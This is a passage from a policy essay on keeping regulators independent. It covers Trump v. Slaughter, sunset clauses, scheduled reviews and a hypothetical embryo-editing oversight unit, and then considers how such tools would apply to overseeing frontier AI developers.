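| Legal basis | Create the body by ministerial decision, then end it the same way | Lobby against a statute, or challenge it in court |
| Appointment and removal | Choose loyal members, leave seats empty or dismiss critics | Press for friendly members, or offer them jobs afterwards |
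| Budget | Cut it, or forbid spending on particular work | Lobby for cuts, or pay the reviewers directly |
| Access to information | Classify it, or rely on voluntary disclosure | Withhold evidence or stop cooperating |
| Staff expertise | Keep pay low and lend the body its own officials | Hire the best specialists away |
| Right to publish | Require clearance, or delete what is already public | Claim that findings reveal trade secrets |

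Britain's AI Council, which had advised ministers since 2019, had a weak legal basis, and its members served fixed terms of up to three years. Carter reports in *AI Council Winds Down as Member Terms Come to an End* that the government let the terms run out and assembled a "wider group of experts" instead. That was in 2023, when the government also set up what is now the AI Security Institute, so ministers were still interested in AI. They wanted different advice and could get it without abolishing the council.

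The Regulatory Horizons Council, a British committee that advises on rules for new technologies, depended on its sponsoring department for staff. Under the *RHC Charter*, an early version of its terms, the council worked at arm's length from government, but civil servants prepared its draft reports and published them. There is no sign that they softened a report, but a minister could have delayed an awkward one without dismissing anyone.

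The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from a study of pollution audits in Gujarat, India, by Esther Duflo and co-authors. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid systematically under-reported pollution. When auditors were instead assigned at random, paid fixed fees from a common pool and checked more closely, their reports became more accurate and pollution fell. *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) cites the study as a warning about AI auditors. The warning applies directly to the external auditors that six AI companies have promised the White House, since each company will choose and pay its own.

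### Trump v. Slaughter

In the United States, protection from dismissal is largely gone. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. By statute, a president could remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these and said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of the dismissed commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

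Slaughter lost *Trump v. Slaughter* in the Supreme Court by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who can answer for its use only if he can dismiss the people exercising it. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had exempted the FTC from this rule on the theory that its work was partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts wrote that an agency carrying out Congress's instructions against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it".

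According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), executive power in this sense includes writing binding rules for companies, judging cases against them and suing them. The president could therefore almost certainly dismiss at will the members of a new federal body that licensed embryo editing or AI training. The Federal Reserve has so far been an exception. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that, on the same day, the Court voted five to four to let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook keep her job while her case continues. But this exception rests on the Reserve's resemblance to the national banks of the early republic, which no new regulator would share.

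An advisory body has a better chance of staying independent. Roberts accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may serve that purpose. Before the ruling, an appeals court had suggested that protection might survive for purely advisory agencies, according to the National Law Review. The Daily Journal's *The unitary executive needs a legislative counterweight* proposed placing such agencies in the legislative branch.

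Congress would probably have to choose between making the bioethics commission that Walters and colleagues propose for heritable editing independent and giving it a veto. Congress may be able to protect the members from dismissal if the commission only advises, but if clinics need its approval, the president can probably dismiss them at will.

A law that tried to give a body both a veto and independence would probably leave it with only the veto, because the Court has usually struck out the invalid removal clause and left the rest of the statute standing. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, asked whether Congress would have given agencies so much power had it known that presidents would control them. Legislators writing new laws can now consider that question before they delegate power.

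They still have some substitutes for protection from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring Senate consent for more posts, a minimum number of members before an agency can act, or more than a bare majority for decisions. If three of five members belong to the president's party, a four-vote rule means they need at least one vote from outside it. The Bulwark carried a similar proposal, under which an agency could act only while members of both parties were serving.

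A president can defeat these rules by dismissing the two opposition members, but the remaining three then cannot decide anything. Trump's dismissals in 2025 left two federal employment boards without enough members to act. Whether this paralysis protects the public depends on what companies may do in the meantime. If they may proceed unless the agency objects, an agency that cannot act cannot stop them. But if they need a licence to train a large model, the paralysis stops them from training, which gives even a president who favours the industry a reason to fill the seats.

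Branch (2026), in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, sees an early effect of the ruling on AI policy. Days later, the FTC issued a statement suggesting that federal consumer law might override some state AI laws, although the statute does not expressly do so. This matched the White House's wish for a single national approach. But Trump had removed the Democratic commissioners more than a year before the ruling, so the FTC might well have issued the same statement if Slaughter had won.

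Wilf-Townsend concludes that the decision rules out one of the most popular proposals for governing AI, an independent federal agency. This may matter less in practice than it sounds, because the three AI bills of December 2026 would all place their regulator in the Commerce Department, under a secretary whom the president could already dismiss. An independent agency also would not have prevented the year's most disputed interventions, because the Defense and Commerce Secretaries would have kept the powers they used. In February the Defense Secretary declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused certain contract terms, and a court then blocked him. In June the Commerce Secretary used export controls against the company. Wilf-Townsend argues that routine testing by outside auditors would leave fewer openings for such orders and give the public an expert opinion to compare with the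 government's.

### Tools for uncertain timing

If nobody knows when a technology will arrive, a legislature can start with a small staff and strong powers to demand information. The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 let the board of the Office of Technology Assessment, made up of senators and representatives, subpoena witnesses and documents. This arrangement helps keep the legislature informed without the expense of a large agency that has nothing to regulate. However, a legislature can easily cut off its funding, as Congress did in 1995 without ever repealing the Act.

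Powers can also stay dormant until a stated event, as Britain's power to license mitochondrial donation did from 2008 until Parliament approved detailed regulations in 2015. Such a trigger stops officials from permitting or restricting something too soon, and avoids the delay of passing a new statute later. It fails if nobody has a duty to declare that the event has happened, or if the only person who can declare it is unwilling to.

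Interim powers can cover the time it takes to set up a body. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, it let the Treasury Secretary exercise the Bureau's functions until the Senate confirmed a director. Two inspectors general concluded that this authority covered work inherited from older regulators but not most of the Bureau's new powers. Senators then blocked the nominee for director, so those powers went unused until President Obama appointed him without the Senate's consent in January 2012. Interim powers are of little use if they don't cover the danger that led to the new law. If they are too broad, a minister may prefer them to the permanent system and delay setting it up.

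Scheduled reviews guard against keeping rules out of habit. Under a British Act of 2015, ministers who make regulations affecting business must usually provide for a review within five years. Many reviews are late. *RPC publishes league table of departments lagging on regulatory evaluation* (Regulatory Policy Committee, 2025) named the late departments in April, and the committee was still reporting on the backlog in December. Gibson and Kenche (2023), in *Are regulations achieving their objectives*, explain that governments give such reviews little priority and that regulation rarely gets the attention or resources that tax and spending do. A late review also has little consequence for a department, because the rule stays in force without it.

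Reviewers need evidence to assess a rule. Molk and Rowell (2016), in *Reregulation and the Regulatory Timeline*, point out that early rules change the industry they govern, so a later regulator cannot simply start again. They suggest building data collection into a rule from the beginning, which makes the rule easier to change. *Evidence-First Regulation* proposes that regulators separate what they can estimate when they issue a rule, what they must learn by observation and what is a value judgement. For embryo editing, regulators must learn the rate of chromosome loss by observation, but the meaning of "serious disease" is mostly a value judgement, so reviewers should not expect more data to settle it.

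Under a sunset clause, a law expires unless the legislature renews it, so a missed review has a consequence. Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2013), in *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law*, argue that an expiring law can also work as an experiment. In their example, 95% of a city's restaurants allow smoking, perhaps only because they always have, and the city bans it for two years. If only 10% allow smoking after the ban expires, the old pattern was a habit that owners and customers did not need, but if 95% do, the ban was correcting a problem that did not exist.

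Letting a rule expire to test whether it is still needed would work for a duty to report embryo research, because the legislature could leave the duty expired if laboratories kept reporting. It would not work for a ban on transferring edited embryos, because the test would be whether children were born after the ban lapsed. Expiry dates can also remove a protection just when people need it, and an industry knows how long it has to wait. They are better suited to powers that may do harm by lasting too long. American law on independent prosecutors for senior officials had an expiry date, and Congress let it lapse in 1999 after both parties came to dislike it.

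Merging a body into an existing regulator saves money and keeps its staff in work, but the larger organisation may have other aims. The Regulatory Horizons Council joined the UK's Regulatory Innovation Office in October 2025. The office's *One Year On* (2025) gives its purpose as helping to make Britain the best place in the world to invest in new technologies and sell them. The council's objective already included the "rapid and safe introduction" of innovations, and its 2026 charter still promises independent advice, so the merger may have changed little. The same merger would have been riskier for a body whose main job was to warn about a technology.

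### What evaluations have found

Since about 2017, researchers and officials have called this kind of work "anticipatory regulation". *Anticipatory regulation* (2017), an essay now published by the Innovation Growth Lab, remarked that the field had no professionals, no handbooks and not much theory. *A working model for anticipatory regulation*, from the British innovation foundation Nesta, then distinguished three approaches. Advisory regulators help new products comply with existing rules, adaptive regulators change the rules to fit the products, and anticipatory regulators study technology that may not yet be ready to use. Nesta named Britain's fertility regulator as one of the few that regularly looked ahead. It found little evidence that any regulator combined all three approaches, and left open whether the work needed a new kind of institution.

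The most detailed recent evidence is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Regulators' Pioneer Fund round 3 final evaluation report* (2026). The fund gave up to £12 million to 24 projects in which British regulators and local authorities tried new methods. The evaluation drew on 99 interviews and similar exercises, and every project's leaders were interviewed. It found strong evidence that regulators had become more willing and able to support innovation, but mostly within the project teams. It found limited evidence that the projects had influenced other regulators.

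Project leaders called the money critical, as grant recipients usually do. Their reports about starting work are more useful for an early body. Short projects had five weeks to set up, over Christmas, and struggled to recruit. Long ones could take up to ten months to set up, and some lost staff and the interest of outside partners before they began. Even a small team with a budget therefore needs most of a year to get started.

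Other evaluations provide less evidence. The Regulatory Horizons Council reviewed its own first four projects in 2022 and listed nine improvements. The National Audit Office's *Regulating for growth* (2026), based partly on a survey of 56 regulators, found that the government wanted regulators to be less risk averse but had not asked departments to say how much risk they would accept. International support for anticipatory governance has grown faster than the evidence for it. The OECD's *Regulatory Policy Outlook* urges governments to scan for emerging challenges, and *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation* (2025) argues that reducing regulatory delay matters more than getting a rule perfect the first time.

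Most of these evaluations assess whether regulators helped new products reach the market. None compares countries that set up an oversight body before a dangerous technology arrived with countries that waited, so they cannot show whether setting one up early prevents harm.

### A ten-person unit

Suppose a country without a fertility regulator expects heritable editing to become safe enough for a first patient in 5 to 20 years, with each year equally likely. Its parliament bans the transfer of edited embryos and creates a ten-person unit: a director, four scientists on loan from universities, two lawyers, two people to run a research register, and one to organise public hearings. At an invented cost of £150,000 per person a year, including offices, the unit costs £1.5 million a year. Over the average wait of 12.5 years, it would cost about £19 million.

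The unit can immediately require laboratories and clinics to report any editing of human embryos and to answer its questions, and a court can fine those that refuse. It takes confidential tips and publishes its findings without a minister's clearance. It can also order a clinic to postpone an embryo transfer for 30 days while the government goes to court, because a reckless doctor may not wait for the technique to be safe. It cannot approve anything, so people who want a lasting ban have less reason to fear it.

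The unit grows to 60 people when two independent laboratories report uniformly edited embryos without large deletions and the unit confirms the results. The statute already contains the larger budget. Requiring two laboratories guards against another reversal like the Columbia team's over large deletions. A false alarm would be expensive because the 50 extra people cost £7.5 million a year, as much as the original unit costs in five years. The unit has 90 days to publish its decision, after which parliament must vote on the question itself. The ban on transfer continues while the unit recruits and parliament writes a licensing law, so a late start delays treatment but does not leave clinics unsupervised.

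Outside experts review the unit every three years, because its own staff should not judge whether their jobs are still necessary. If the forecast is right, the technique has a 20% chance of becoming safe in any given three-year period after year 5. With reviews alone, the experts would notice this 18 months late on average, so the statute also needs the trigger.

The unit closes if two reviews in a row find that nobody is likely to make the technique safe within 20 years. A simple expiry date would be riskier, because if the law expired in year 15, there would be a one in three chance that the technology was still to come. After the unit closes, the ban stays, and the reporting powers and one official move to the medicines regulator. This statute would have to name embryos explicitly to avoid a gap like the one left by UKXIRA's closure.

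In the United States, *Slaughter* would make it sensible to split the unit between Congress and the FDA. An office in Congress could study the field and publish, and a committee could issue subpoenas on its behalf. The FDA would hold the power to stop a transfer.

### What would still work for AI

The powers to demand information, publish and order a short halt would all be useful for AI from the first day, but the three years between reviews would be too long. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every three and a half to seven months, it would grow between 35-fold and about 1,250-fold in that time. With quarterly reviews, it would less than double from one review to the next.

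One credible test result should be enough to require a pause in the activity, with a quick appeal to a court. Waiting for two laboratories to confirm the result would be a mistake, because a rival company may not reproduce a dangerous ability until it has built a dangerous model of its own. A ban protects the public while the embryo unit grows. There is no equivalent for AI models already in use, but a legislature could ban abilities that companies have not yet reached.

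Ten people could not oversee six leading companies. That is fewer than two people per company, and the companies could easily outbid the government for the good ones. Outside auditors would help with both problems if the regulator assigned them at random and paid them from a common fund, as in Gujarat. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, according to Wilf-Townsend. *Slaughter* concerns only the federal government, so states can still protect their own regulators from dismissal if their constitutions allow it.

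Expiry dates make sense for technical definitions, which soon go out of date, but not for the power to inspect. A company that knew inspections would end in two years could postpone its riskiest work until then. Merging the unit into CAISI would be quicker than creating a new agency. However, CAISI belongs to a department that also promotes American business, much like the British office that absorbed the Regulatory Horizons Council.

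Publication is the hardest part to transfer, because some findings could help attackers or rival developers. METR dealt with this in its study of Anthropic by disclosing that the company had redacted evidence. When a public body has to keep evidence secret, a statute could give it the right to say so and to publish its conclusion, even if a minister or company objected.
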